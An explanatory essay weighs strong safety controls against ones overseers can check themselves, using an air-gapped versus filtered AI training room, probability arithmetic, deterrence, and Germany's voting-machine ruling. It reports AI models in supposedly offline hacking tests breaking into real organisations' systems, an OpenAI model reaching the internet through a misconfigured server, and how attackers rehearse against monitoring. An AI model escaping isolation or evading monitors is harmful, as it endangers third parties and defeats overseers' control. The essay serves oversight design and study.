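# Strong safety controls and checkable ones: when overseers should prefer what they can verify themselves

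## What it means to check a safety control

A safety control is a rule, device or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm. Examples include speed limits, pressure valves, bans on a class of weapon and programs that block dangerous requests to an AI model. The *overseer* must decide whether a control is good enough and answer for that decision. The overseer may be a regulator, a legislature, a treaty partner, a company board or a citizen, and usually knows the control less well than the *operator*, whose conduct the control limits. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a similar distinction between control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which belongs to governance or comes after the event.

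A control's *strength* is how much it would reduce harm if it were genuine and worked as claimed. Its *legibility* is how little special knowledge a person needs to check it first-hand. Some strong controls are legible only to a few engineers. Some controls that anyone can check are weak, and others forbid a lot of harmless activity along with the harmful.

A government inspector might have to approve the room where a company trains AI models capable of breaking into computers. The company offers two designs. In the first, called an air gap, no cable leaves the room and no machine inside has a working radio. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines the term as physical segregation that leaves a computer unable to connect to others by wire or wirelessly, so that staff must carry data in and out on something like a USB stick. In the second, the machines stay online and software filters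 whatever data leaves. An inspector with no technical training can walk round the air-gapped room, follow the cables and confirm much of the claim that it is disconnected, but the filtered room looks the same whether or not its filter works.

Both rooms resemble controls in use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a filtering control. It combines sealed software compartments for untrusted code, network barriers designed so that one breach does not open a way to the internet, and detectors that read a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more elaborate automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Judging whether all this works requires knowledge of operating systems, networks and neural networks. Two months later the company moved some way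 towards the unconnected room. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. A few outside connections remain because the company needs them to run and monitor its tests. OpenAI used its own models to test the new defences, and they found flaws there too.

Outsiders often ask why AI laboratories do not just disconnect their data centres. A Ukrainian-language news item, *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), reports two responses. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that the question appears under almost every post, and took this as a sign of how far public understanding lags behind the problems the laboratories face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting the data centres would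 in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the expense for a company that did it alone.

Suppose the engineers are right that a good filter would stop as much harm as an air gap at a fraction of the cost. It might even stop more, since staff with a working connection have less reason to carry memory sticks past the guard. The inspector still cannot tell a good filter from a bad one. When should an overseer prefer a control they can check themselves to one that experts rate higher? Ease of checking is one safety property among several, and an overseer can partly calculate how much strength or useful work is worth giving up for it. But "check" first needs a more exact meaning, because an inspector who asks whether the room is safe is asking several questions at once.

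### Four claims about one control

The *design claim* is that the control would work if somebody built it as described. The argument for the air gap is simply that a machine with no link to the outside cannot send anything out. The filter's argument has to cover every way a program might disguise a message and how the filter handles each one.

The *installation claim* is that the installed control matches its design. Nuclear inspectors check this separately, first examining the operator's description of a plant and then visiting to confirm that the builders followed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows what can happen without such a visit. Anthropic had its Claude models attempt hacking exercises in test environments built by an outside partner, and told the models that they had no internet access. Neither company knew that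 a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April 2026. Anthropic found it in July, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and by September had counted four incidents, all in exercises from the same partner. The design was sound, but the models were not running in the sealed environment it specified. Anthropic lists validating every path to the internet before a test begins as one measure that would have exposed the error sooner. A person with no training could have made a crude version of that check by trying to open a web page from one of the machines.

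Looking is not always enough to check even an air gap. In 2022, members of a network security mailing list run by a forum of browser makers and website certificate issuers debated how to define the term. The standard wording required that two systems "are not connected physically". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to Ben Wilson's proposal to add "or wirelessly". A visitor could check the old wording by tracing every cable, but could easily miss a fingernail-sized radio chip that would violate the new wording.

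The next claim, the *operation claim*, is that the control is still running. Evidence for it goes out of date. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, sets goals for how often and how intensively its inspectors must return, and IAEA (2025) reported that verification of Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue. Financial auditors face the same problem with controls carried out by people. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its 2006 auditing rule, since amended, required them to determine whether a control "operated as designed" and whether the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so effectively. The second requirement matters for AI. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a human approves each automated decision as a formality, so the process only appears to involve human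 judgment. A visitor who saw somebody at the desk would wrongly conclude that the control was working.

The last claim is the *bypass claim*, that nothing goes round the control. It is the hardest to establish because the evidence lies outside the control itself. An inspector can spend a week in the unconnected room and learn nothing about another room across town. The IAEA reports separately on whether the nuclear material a state declared stayed in peaceful use and whether all of the state's nuclear material did. In 2024 it had wider rights of access in 137 states that had signed an extra protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 it could conclude this only for declared material. Computer security has a narrower version of the bypass claim. According to the US government's catalogue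 of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the part of a system that decides each request for access should be tamperproof, "always invoked" and small enough for complete analysis and testing. "Always invoked" means that no request on that computer bypasses the check, but it does not cover other computers.

Applied to the two rooms, the claims come out like this:

| Claim | Unconnected room | Filtered room |
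|---|---|---|
| Design | Anyone can follow the argument | Security engineers, after long study, and they may disagree |
| Installation | A visitor can trace cables; finding a hidden radio takes a technician with a detector | Engineers with access to the running code and its settings |
| Operation | A visitor, for the hour of the visit; seals and return visits stretch this | A visitor can send a forbidden test message and watch the filter stop it; anything fuller takes engineers |
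| Bypass | Guards can search for memory sticks; finding a second room takes an investigation | The same, plus engineers to hunt for unfiltered network paths |

A layperson can see the filter stop a test message but can't tell whether it would stop a clever one. A layperson can't fully check the air gap either. Calling a control "checkable" is therefore incomplete without saying who can check it, which claim they can check, and what drawbacks the check has. The question of who can check was central when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on voting machines in 2009. The need to specify the claim is an old point in computer security. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* puts it this way: "A trusted system must be trusted for something". The drawback may be wages or delay, and is often the exposure of secrets that the operator has good reason to keep.

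The person who carries out the check, the *verifier*, need not be the overseer. The overseer wants *assurance*, a justified confidence that the control is in place and works, and a trusted verifier can supply some of it. Adding more verifiers is not enough by itself. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's mistakes, but not for a reviewer's lack of the understanding needed to spot a given kind of failure. For example, ten untrained visitors to the filtered room learn about as much as one.

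### What legibility is not

In everyday talk, people confuse legibility with four other properties, and an overseer who settles for one of them may get much less than they expected.

*Transparency* means that the operator publishes information. OpenAI published a good deal about its monitoring, including an estimate that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A legislator can read all of this and still be unable to check whether the detectors catch anything. By contrast, the owner of a locked door may publish nothing, but any passer-by can check the lock by trying the handle. Transparency helps make a control legible, and Manheim and Homewood count it among the things an overseer of AI usually needs, but a published document is only the operator's account until somebody checks it against the actual system.

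*Explainability* means that a person or tool can give reasons for what a system does. If an overseer had asked in May 2026 why Anthropic's hacking exercises were safe, the staff could have answered clearly and in good faith that the machines had no internet access, and the answer would have been false. An overseer can also check a control without any explanation. The safety switch in a household fuse box has a test button, and a person who presses it and sees the lights go out has checked that the switch trips, without knowing how it detects a fault.

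*Simplicity*, in the sense of having few parts, is a more plausible cause of legibility. Engineers have long preferred small security mechanisms because other engineers can more easily get them right and show that they are right. But a cryptographic routine may fit on one page and still be opaque to nearly everybody. Constantin reports that the fault that let an OpenAI model onto the internet in September 2026 was a misconfigured server of the kind that turns website names into addresses, and few inspectors would have known to look there. A lorry's speed limiter contains a fair amount of electronics and software, yet a passenger with a stopwatch can test it between two kilometre posts.

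*Auditability* is the concept closest to legibility, and confusing the two is probably the most harmful mistake. A control is auditable if a specialist could check it. Company accounts are auditable in this sense, though most shareholders could not test the controls behind them. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software is better than a person for inspecting secrets, because people remember what they see, whereas all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose. That holds for a party that employs programmers, but a parliament or small state without them has to trust someone else's account of what the code does. It then has to decide which specialists to believe and consider what they stand to gain, which is a different problem from checking the code and sometimes an easier one.

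### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what we know about the trade-off between how strong a safety control is and how easy it is to check comes from four fields, two in engineering and two in the policing of agreements.

*Formal verification* uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do. Somebody first writes the specification. A person, or increasingly an AI system, then constructs a proof that holds for every input the specification covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. A program called a proof checker checks each step. The overseer doesn't need to follow the proof, but does depend on the *trusted part*, which consists of the checker, the hardware it runs on and anything else that must work correctly for the result to be valid. The overseer also depends on the specification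 matching what people wanted.

A *safety case* is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator usually writes it. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can see which test supports each conclusion. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as an "aspirational north star" for the company's own training runs. It acknowledges that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody had planned for.

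*Arms-control inspection* deals with an operator that may be trying to cheat and also has legitimate secrets. Harack contrasts it with a parent checking whether a child has brushed their teeth. The parent can usually tell, even if the child tries hard to fool them, while information about a nuclear-armed state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Inspectors count and measure objects, put seals on them and come back later to check. Where the object is secret, they may use an *information barrier*, a device that measures it and displays only pass or fail. The host must then believe that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must believe that the host has not rigged it.

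The *governance of AI compute* is the youngest of the four. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they do. Chips sit in buildings and draw power, so an outsider can in principle count them, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. Much of the work takes the problem from arms control and tries to solve it with cryptography. The operator runs an agreed test program on its own private data, and the verifier receives the result with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Harack notes that the verifier may need to keep the test secret as well, partly because an operator who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass. If the test is secret, citizens and legislators cannot read it either.

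## Strength, and how much of it an overseer can count on

Engineers who rate the filtered room above the unconnected one assume that the filter works. An overseer who cannot confirm this has to rate the filter's strength lower the more they doubt that it works.

Call a control *sound* if it is genuine and works as claimed. Let h₀ be the chance of a serious accident in a year with no control, h the chance with a sound control, and q the overseer's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the control is sound. The expected harm is then

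E = q·h + (1 − q)·h₀

Doubts about the design, the installation, the operation and possible bypasses all lower q. If an inspector is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the inspector should be only about 81% sure of the control as a whole.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use an equation of the same form to correct scientists' estimates of catastrophic risk. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it does, the true figure is just over one in a million. They also examine a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. An analysis behind its safety report put the yearly risk of creating a particle that could consume the Earth below two in a billion. The analysis needed about 30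 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a gap in the argument and repaired it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts, arguing that when experts put a risk very low, a judge is left to weigh mainly the chance that the experts are wrong.

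### Two controls compared

Suppose that without controls, there is a 10% chance each year that a model escapes the room and does serious damage. A working filter would cut this to 0.5%. A working air gap would cut it only to 2%, because staff still carry memory sticks in and out. The inspector is 80% confident that the filter works and 99% confident that the air gap does.

| Control | Yearly risk if sound | Inspector's confidence | Expected yearly risk |
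|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Filter (strong) | 0.5% | 0.80 | 2.40% |
| Air gap (simple) | 2% | 0.99 | 2.08% |

The inspector should choose the air gap, even though a sound filter is four times as good as a sound air gap. Of the filter's 2.4% risk, 2 percentage points come from the possibility that it does not work. Improving its design would therefore help very little, since even a filter that removed all risk when it worked would leave a risk of 2% at the same level of confidence. Raising the inspector's confidence, q, helps more, and the filter becomes the better choice once q passes about 0.83.

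The filter's designers may have good grounds for being 97% confident in it. For them the expected risk is about 0.8%, so they will sincerely recommend the filter to an inspector. The inspector is still right to turn it down, because the two sides have seen different evidence.

The air gap's lead is narrow, though. If the inspector's confidence in it drops below 0.95, the filter is the better choice even at 0.80. That could easily happen where the operator is a capable state. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an inspector would have to rule out leaks by sound and through staff as well as by radio.

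The inspector can also have the filter tested. Suppose an outside team spends a month trying to smuggle data through it, and this test exposes half of all unsound filters and never fails a sound one. Out of 100 such filters, 80 are sound and pass, and 10 of the 20 unsound ones also pass. A filter that passes is therefore sound in 80 cases out of 90, which raises q to 0.89 and cuts the expected risk to about 1.56%, making the filter preferable to the air gap. If the filter fails, the inspector can install the air gap instead. Even though the test misses half of the unsound filters, it lowers the expected risk, averaged over both outcomes, from 2.08% to about 1.61%.

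### Partial protection and false security

The formula assumes that an unsound control gives no protection at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make the same assumption about backup safety systems and call it "(very) conservative". It is often too harsh, since a filter with a hole in it may still stop clumsy attempts, and here it favours the air gap. If an unsound control of either kind halved the risk to 5%, the filter's expected risk would be 1.4% and the air gap's 2.03%. The filter has the lower expected risk as soon as an unsound control still prevents about a sixth of the harm. An overseer therefore needs to ask how a control is likely to fail, because a badly configured filter usually stops something, while one that the operator has secretly switched off stops nothing.

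A control can be worse than none if people relax because of it. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic wrongly believed to be offline, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that the company builds into its released models, as is standard for such tests. It is hard to imagine the staff allowing that on machines they knew were connected. Suppose such misplaced trust raises the risk to 15%. The filter's expected risk is then 3.4%, while the air gap's rises only to 2.13%. But the control that failed in Anthropic's exercises was the simple one, isolation from the internet, so even a control that is easy to check deserves a high q only after somebody has checked it.

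### Using both

An overseer who can have both controls should usually use both. On average, the filter leaves 24% of the original risk and the air gap leaves 20.8%. If their failures are independent and their effects multiply, together they leave about 5% of the original risk, or a yearly risk of 0.5%. Harack and colleagues calculate detection the same way, so a cheat with a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another has a 1% chance of beating both.

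These sums assume that safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the ten are no better than one. Dung and Mai then examined seven real safety techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar worry about software that AI models write, defend and test. Models trained in similar ways have the same blind spots, and the paper cites evidence that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Adding a second AI detector to the filtered room may therefore achieve less than the detector's own test scores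 suggest. Pulling out the network cable fails for different reasons than a detector does. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

For the two rooms, combining the filter and the air gap would reduce risk even if their failures overlapped completely. Suppose the filter is unsound whenever the air gap is, and every accident that gets past a working filter would also get past the air gap. Together they would still leave a risk of 0.88%, well under half of what either leaves alone.

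Nuclear engineers have paired a complex control with a simple one in this way. Littlewood and Rushby describe Sizewell B, a British power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that its designers might credibly claim it has no design faults.

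The backup's simplicity also makes the pair easier to assess. With two complex systems, an assessor cannot just multiply the failure rates, because some situations are difficult for both, so when one fails the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby show that with a simple backup, an assessor who knows the relevant probabilities can multiply the chance that the complex system fails on a given occasion by the chance that the simple one contains any fault at all. This works because whether the simple system has a fault is fixed by its design and does not depend on how difficult the occasion is. The assessor then adds an allowance for causes that would defeat both systems, such as a shared sensor breaking or a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000,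 partly because they can never quite rule out such causes. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and the allowance is one in 100,000, then the pair fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands, and the allowance accounts for half of that figure.

Each additional system that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down unnecessarily. Controls can conflict with each other, too. Harack and colleagues point out that monitoring requires information to leave a building, so a facility with no outside connection is harder to monitor remotely.

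An overseer has to choose between a strong control and a simple one only when the two compete for money, attention or political consent. OpenAI had enough money in August 2026 to do several things at once. SecurityWeek reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, while moving untrusted code into stronger sealed compartments. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expected the measures to squeeze profit margins through extra computing and to keep business customers waiting longer for new models. But a small regulator may have enough staff to follow only one control properly, and a treaty partner who agrees to one kind of inspection may refuse a second.

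### Weak controls and blunt ones

Many simple controls that people describe as weak are actually strong but *blunt*, meaning that they prevent the harm by also forbidding a lot of harmless activity. Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from giving out recipes for poisons. It could block a list of forbidden words, which anyone can read and test, but this control is weak because a user can get an answer by rephrasing the question. The company could instead use a blunt control and make the chatbot refuse every question about chemistry. This is just as easy to check and stops far more poisoners, but it also turns away every pupil who wants help with chemistry homework.

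The overseer therefore weighs strength, legibility and whatever people have to give up. The expected-harm formula covers only the first two, but putting a monetary value on the harm lets the overseer compare it with the third. Suppose an accident in the filtered room would cost £100 million. The filter's expected risk of 2.4% then amounts to £2.4 million a year. The inspector could instead order the company to close the room. Anyone can check that by seeing whether the power is off, and it might leave a risk of 0.3%, or £0.3 million a year. Closure is the better choice if the work in the room is worth less than £2.1 million a year. If an accident would cost £100 billion, that threshold rises to £2.1 billion. Negotiators accept this kind of trade when they ban a whole class of weapon in a treaty.

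A control may fail because it is too blunt. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" for whatever developers sacrifice to make a system safe, and give the example of a rule against building AI beyond the level of 2010. The rule is easy to understand, and AI of that level could not cause a catastrophe, but stronger systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway. An overseer who adopts a blunt rule because it is easy to check has to expect more people to look for ways around it.

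### Deterring a cheat

The operator's choices partly determine q. An operator who expects inspectors to discover a disabled filter has less reason to disable it, so a check can prevent violations as well as find them.

Cryptographers Aumann and Lindell (2010) study this kind of operator in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They define a *covert adversary* as one who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which they believe describes many people in business, politics and diplomacy. They rate a procedure by the minimum probability that it exposes an attempt to cheat. One of their procedures lets two parties run a program on their combined private data. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program, and the other picks all but one of them to unscramble and inspect. A party who has doctored one copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened. With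 three copies, and a comparable safeguard on the input data, the procedure exposes at least half of all attempts. With ten of each, it exposes about nine tenths. Making cheating impossible generally takes much more computation.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. If breaking an agreement is worth 10 to the cheat and exposure would mean a loss of 40, any detection rate above 25% is enough. Aumann and Lindell add that deterrence is weaker when a cheat keeps the proceeds after exposure, like a bank robber who goes to prison but keeps the money. If exposure also wipes out the gain, any rate above 20% is enough.

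A fairly crude check can therefore deter cheating, especially if the cheat has to break the rules many times to gain anything. If a check has an independent 5% chance of catching each violation, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. Designers of AI monitoring rely on this when they propose to check a random sample of workloads. But Cankaya notes that patient attackers can weaken the effect by rehearsing in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and then using only the methods that worked.

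Detecting a violation is also different from proving one. As Cankaya points out, a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip, or a mistake in the checking software. If the operator can plausibly blame half of all detections on a malfunction, the deterrent effect falls by half. If the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Legible controls have an advantage here because the verifier usually has to convince somebody else. Members of a parliament can see for themselves that somebody has cut a seal, but they have to decide which side's experts to believe about an odd entry in a computer log.

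Two limits of deterrence matter when choosing between controls. A blunt rule makes cheating more profitable than a rule that forbids less, so it needs a better chance of detection or a heavier penalty. The threat of exposure also does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as when Anthropic and its partner unintentionally left the test machines online.

### When nobody can measure q

Critics may fairly object that the 80% in the example is made up, and that no overseer can measure their confidence in a filter so precisely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but people have to work with them when they can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is also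 a choice. An inspector who refuses to estimate q must still approve one of the two rooms, or neither.

A rough range for q is often enough. With the air gap at 0.99, an inspector who puts the filter's q somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8 should choose the air gap, and one who puts it between 0.85 and 0.95 should choose the filter. The inspector can also work backwards and ask the operator for evidence that the filter's q is at least 0.83. Ord and colleagues did something similar with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They supposed that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that the chance of a serious flaw in its safety argument was only one in 10,000. The chance of disaster, given a flaw, would then have to be below 0.15%, and they could find no argument for a figure that low. They also used the rate at which journals retract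 papers as a minimum for how often scientific arguments are seriously wrong. An inspector could use track records too, by asking how many similar filters have turned out to be faulty.

If q could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95 for the filter and from 0.95 to 0.99 for the air gap, the formula does not show which control leaves less risk. A cautious inspector might compare the worst cases, 3.35% for the filter and 2.4% for the air gap, and choose the air gap. Another cautious inspector, who wants to limit how much worse their choice could turn out than the alternative, should pick the filter, which could be worse by at most 1.27 percentage points, compared with 1.43 for the air gap. Worst-case reasoning also depends on an estimate of the lowest believable value of q. If both controls might be worthless, both have a worst-case risk of 10%, and the comparison doesn't favor either. For an inspector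 in this position, a month of outside testing may be more useful than any rule for choosing under uncertainty, since even an imperfect test can narrow the range.

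## Being able to check without expert knowledge

In the calculations for the two rooms, legibility mattered only because it raised q, the inspector's confidence that a control was sound. Outside testing that raised q by the same amount would have been just as useful. Some people value legibility for a different reason and would not accept a specialist's test instead, however good it was. Debates about voting machines often confuse the two reasons, which rest on different premises and apply to different controls.

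### The safety argument

1. A control protects people only if it is really in place and working.
2. The operator may report that it works when it does not, by mistake or in order to deceive.
3. An overseer who cannot check the control must depend on somebody who can.
4. If that person is careless, mistaken or dishonest, the overseer usually cannot tell.

An overseer therefore has a reason to prefer a control they can check themselves, unless it is too much weaker than the alternative. They have less reason to do so if they can catch bad specialists, for example by planting faults for them to find.

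The argument has a gap, because overseers also make mistakes, and they can't see those either. The conclusion follows only if the overseer's check is less likely to fail unnoticed than the specialist's. That is plausible when the check is whether a door's seal is broken, but much less plausible when a layperson performs a simple step whose meaning depends on complicated machinery.

The argument also doesn't show that everyone should be able to check. If one competent and honest person inspects a dam and has the power to close it, everyone in the valley is safer, including people who have never heard of the inspection.

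### The legitimacy argument

1. Some decisions bind people whether or not they like the outcome.
2. People bound in this way are entitled to satisfy themselves that the decision came about properly.
3. Someone who takes a specialist's word for it has not satisfied themselves.
4. Most of the people bound are not specialists.

So people without special knowledge should be able to check the essential steps of such a decision. With a team of specialists who never made mistakes or lied, q would be 1, and the safety argument would give no reason to want a legible control. The legitimacy argument would still apply, because everyone else would still be taking the team's word.

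The premise about entitlement is the most open to dispute. Citizens let officials approve medicines and bridges without claiming a right to verify the calculations, so a defender of the argument has to explain why some decisions are different. There is a good explanation for elections. Officials get their authority from them, so a government that vouches for the count is vouching for its own appointment. A similar case is hard to make for a pressure valve, and the legitimacy argument has little force for most safety controls. Even where it applies, it does not show that a procedure laypeople can check gives more accurate results.

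### Germany's voting machines

The clearest test of both arguments is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. One of the two men who challenged the election said the computers were used in at least 1,921 polling districts across 39 constituencies. Voters pressed keys laid out like a ballot paper, and a small screen showed their choice. The machine stored the votes only on a removable memory module and printed the totals at the end of the day.

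The complainants said that nobody at a polling station could tell whether a machine was running the software that a federal technical institute had tested. Each machine could display a checksum, a short number calculated from its program. But the program itself calculated the number, so a doctored program could display the expected one. The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, had studied a similar Dutch model and told the court that a person with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes. It also warned that stronger technical security would make the machines more complicated, so even fewer people could examine them.

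The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It drew this rule from the constitution's provisions on elections and democracy. On safety, it observed that outsiders can hardly recognise a software error, and that one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it. Fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. On legitimacy, it said that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them must also be the citizens' task, and the state's duty to run elections properly was not enough.

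The ministry and the Bundestag had argued that many safeguards together made up for what voters could not see, while the complainants had asked for the source code, the program text that engineers read and edit. The court considered each possible substitute:

| Substitute | Why the court found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Official approval of a sample machine | Only specialists can evaluate it, and it happens long before the vote |
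| Seals, guarded storage, local organisation and criminal penalties | They do not let citizens check the essential steps for themselves |
| Published source code and test reports | Again, only interested specialists can evaluate them |
| Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters | It shows that the machine handled the right number of votes, but not whom they were for |
| Reading the memory module a second time | It recounts electronic votes that nobody could check when the machine recorded them |

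The last two would not support even the safety argument, because a machine that moved votes from one party to another would pass both. The rest could be quite good evidence. The court rejected these substitutes because a citizen who relies on them is still relying on somebody else. It did not find that the institute had tested the machines badly, and it left open whether the ministry should have released the documents.

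The rule has exceptions. Postal voting restricts public monitoring, but the court accepts it because it helps more people to vote, which the constitution also protects. Officials may also do some preparatory work out of public view before an election committee determines the result in public. The court saw no reason why ballot secrecy should prevent voters from checking that a machine had recorded their choice correctly. It also did not accept speed as a justification, noting that Germany usually has a preliminary result within hours without machines.

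Electronic voting machines could meet the rule if they also recorded each vote in a form that the voter could see. The court's examples were a machine that prints the vote on paper for the voter to check before casting it, a digital pen that records marks as the voter makes them on a ballot paper, and a scanner that reads paper ballots. It left open whether other technologies might qualify. The Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* (2022) says that the judgment did not ban voting computers in principle. *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, published by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions, says that the judgment ended their use in practice and that Germany made no further moves to adopt machines that would comply. Voters and election staff had generally liked the old machines.

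The court let the 2005 result stand. It found no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, and it judged the possible effect on the distribution of seats at most marginal. The breach was unintentional, and the court gave more weight to keeping the elected parliament. One complainant had argued that he should not have to prove a different result, since the machines had destroyed the means of proving one. His argument has some force, because when manipulation would leave no trace, the absence of traces is weak evidence that none occurred. The court's decision makes more sense as a judgment about remedies, since unseating members of parliament would do certain harm to correct an error that nobody can show.

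### Miscounts and empty public benches

Paper counts go wrong too, because counters misread crosses or add up columns badly and voters spoil ballots by accident. The Federal Constitutional Court conceded that such errors happen repeatedly. In a country with honest officials and little fraud, an unchecked machine might well produce a more accurate total than tired volunteers. The safety argument would then favour the machine, unless the small chance of a large, hidden error outweighed the frequent small ones. The small errors are likely to differ between polling stations and may partly cancel out, whereas a faulty program can push every total in the same direction.

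The court avoided this trade-off by pointing out that a machine with a separate paper record can provide the accuracy and still be checked without expert knowledge. That answer depends on the paper record being cheap and effective. The ministry had objected that people can tamper with paper, and that a record printed by a suspect machine would not make people trust the machine. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a printed slip that nobody reads, but much less so for a ballot that voters mark by hand.

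Few citizens ever watch a vote count. This hardly affects the legitimacy argument, since people keep a right even if they never use it. It matters much more for the safety argument, because a check that nobody performs catches nothing. But a few unpredictable observers still help, as do the few voters who read their printed ballots, because even a crude check can deter a cheat who has to act many times.

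What happens after a voter notices a changed vote is less certain. Officials can easily blame a single complaint on the voter pressing the wrong key, and the voter may have no proof of what they pressed. Officials would need to decide before the election how many complaints justify taking a machine out of service.

### A mathematical check for every voter

Cryptographers have proposed giving voters better evidence than a view of the counting table. In *end-to-end verifiable* voting, the system produces evidence at each stage from the voter's choice to the final total. The version that the Spanish company Scytl built for Swiss Post, which Haines, Lewis and colleagues describe in *How not to prove your election outcome*, was meant to work like this:

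1. Before the vote, a printing office posts each voter a sheet with a different secret code beside every option.
2. The voter chooses an option on a computer or phone, which encrypts the vote and sends it to the election servers.
3. The servers work out the code for the vote they received and send it back. The voter compares it with the sheet. If a virus on the computer had changed the vote, the wrong code should appear.
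4. If the code matches, the voter confirms the vote.
5. After voting closes, several servers take turns to shuffle the encrypted votes and disguise them afresh, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server produces a mathematical proof that the same votes came out as went in, without revealing the order.
6. The servers decrypt the shuffled votes and prove that they did so correctly. Auditors then run a program that checks all the proofs.

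In the fullest form of such systems, anyone can download the proofs and check them, and the proofs hold even if every server is dishonest. The Swiss rules required a slightly weaker guarantee, which had to hold only if at least one server component was honest. Everyone also had to trust the printing office, which could have helped a cheat send back the expected codes.

Swiss Post opened this system to public attack in February 2019. Within weeks, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that a dishonest server could change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed verification.

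The flaw concerned *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. A server fixes a number at the start of the proof without revealing it, and must not be able to change it later. To commit to a number *a*, it picks a random number *r* and calculates

C = Hʳ · Gᵃ

where H and G are public values in a kind of arithmetic that makes powers easy to calculate and very hard to undo. The server opens the envelope by revealing *a* and *r*. This is safe only if the server does not know a number *e* for which G = Hᵉ. Suppose it does know, and *e* is 3. It commits to *a* = 1 with *r* = 5, which gives H⁵ · H³ = H⁸. Later it can claim that *a* was 2 and *r* was 2, because H² · H⁶ is also H⁸. Both openings are arithmetically perfect. In general, the server can replace *a* with any number *b* by changing *r* to *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*).

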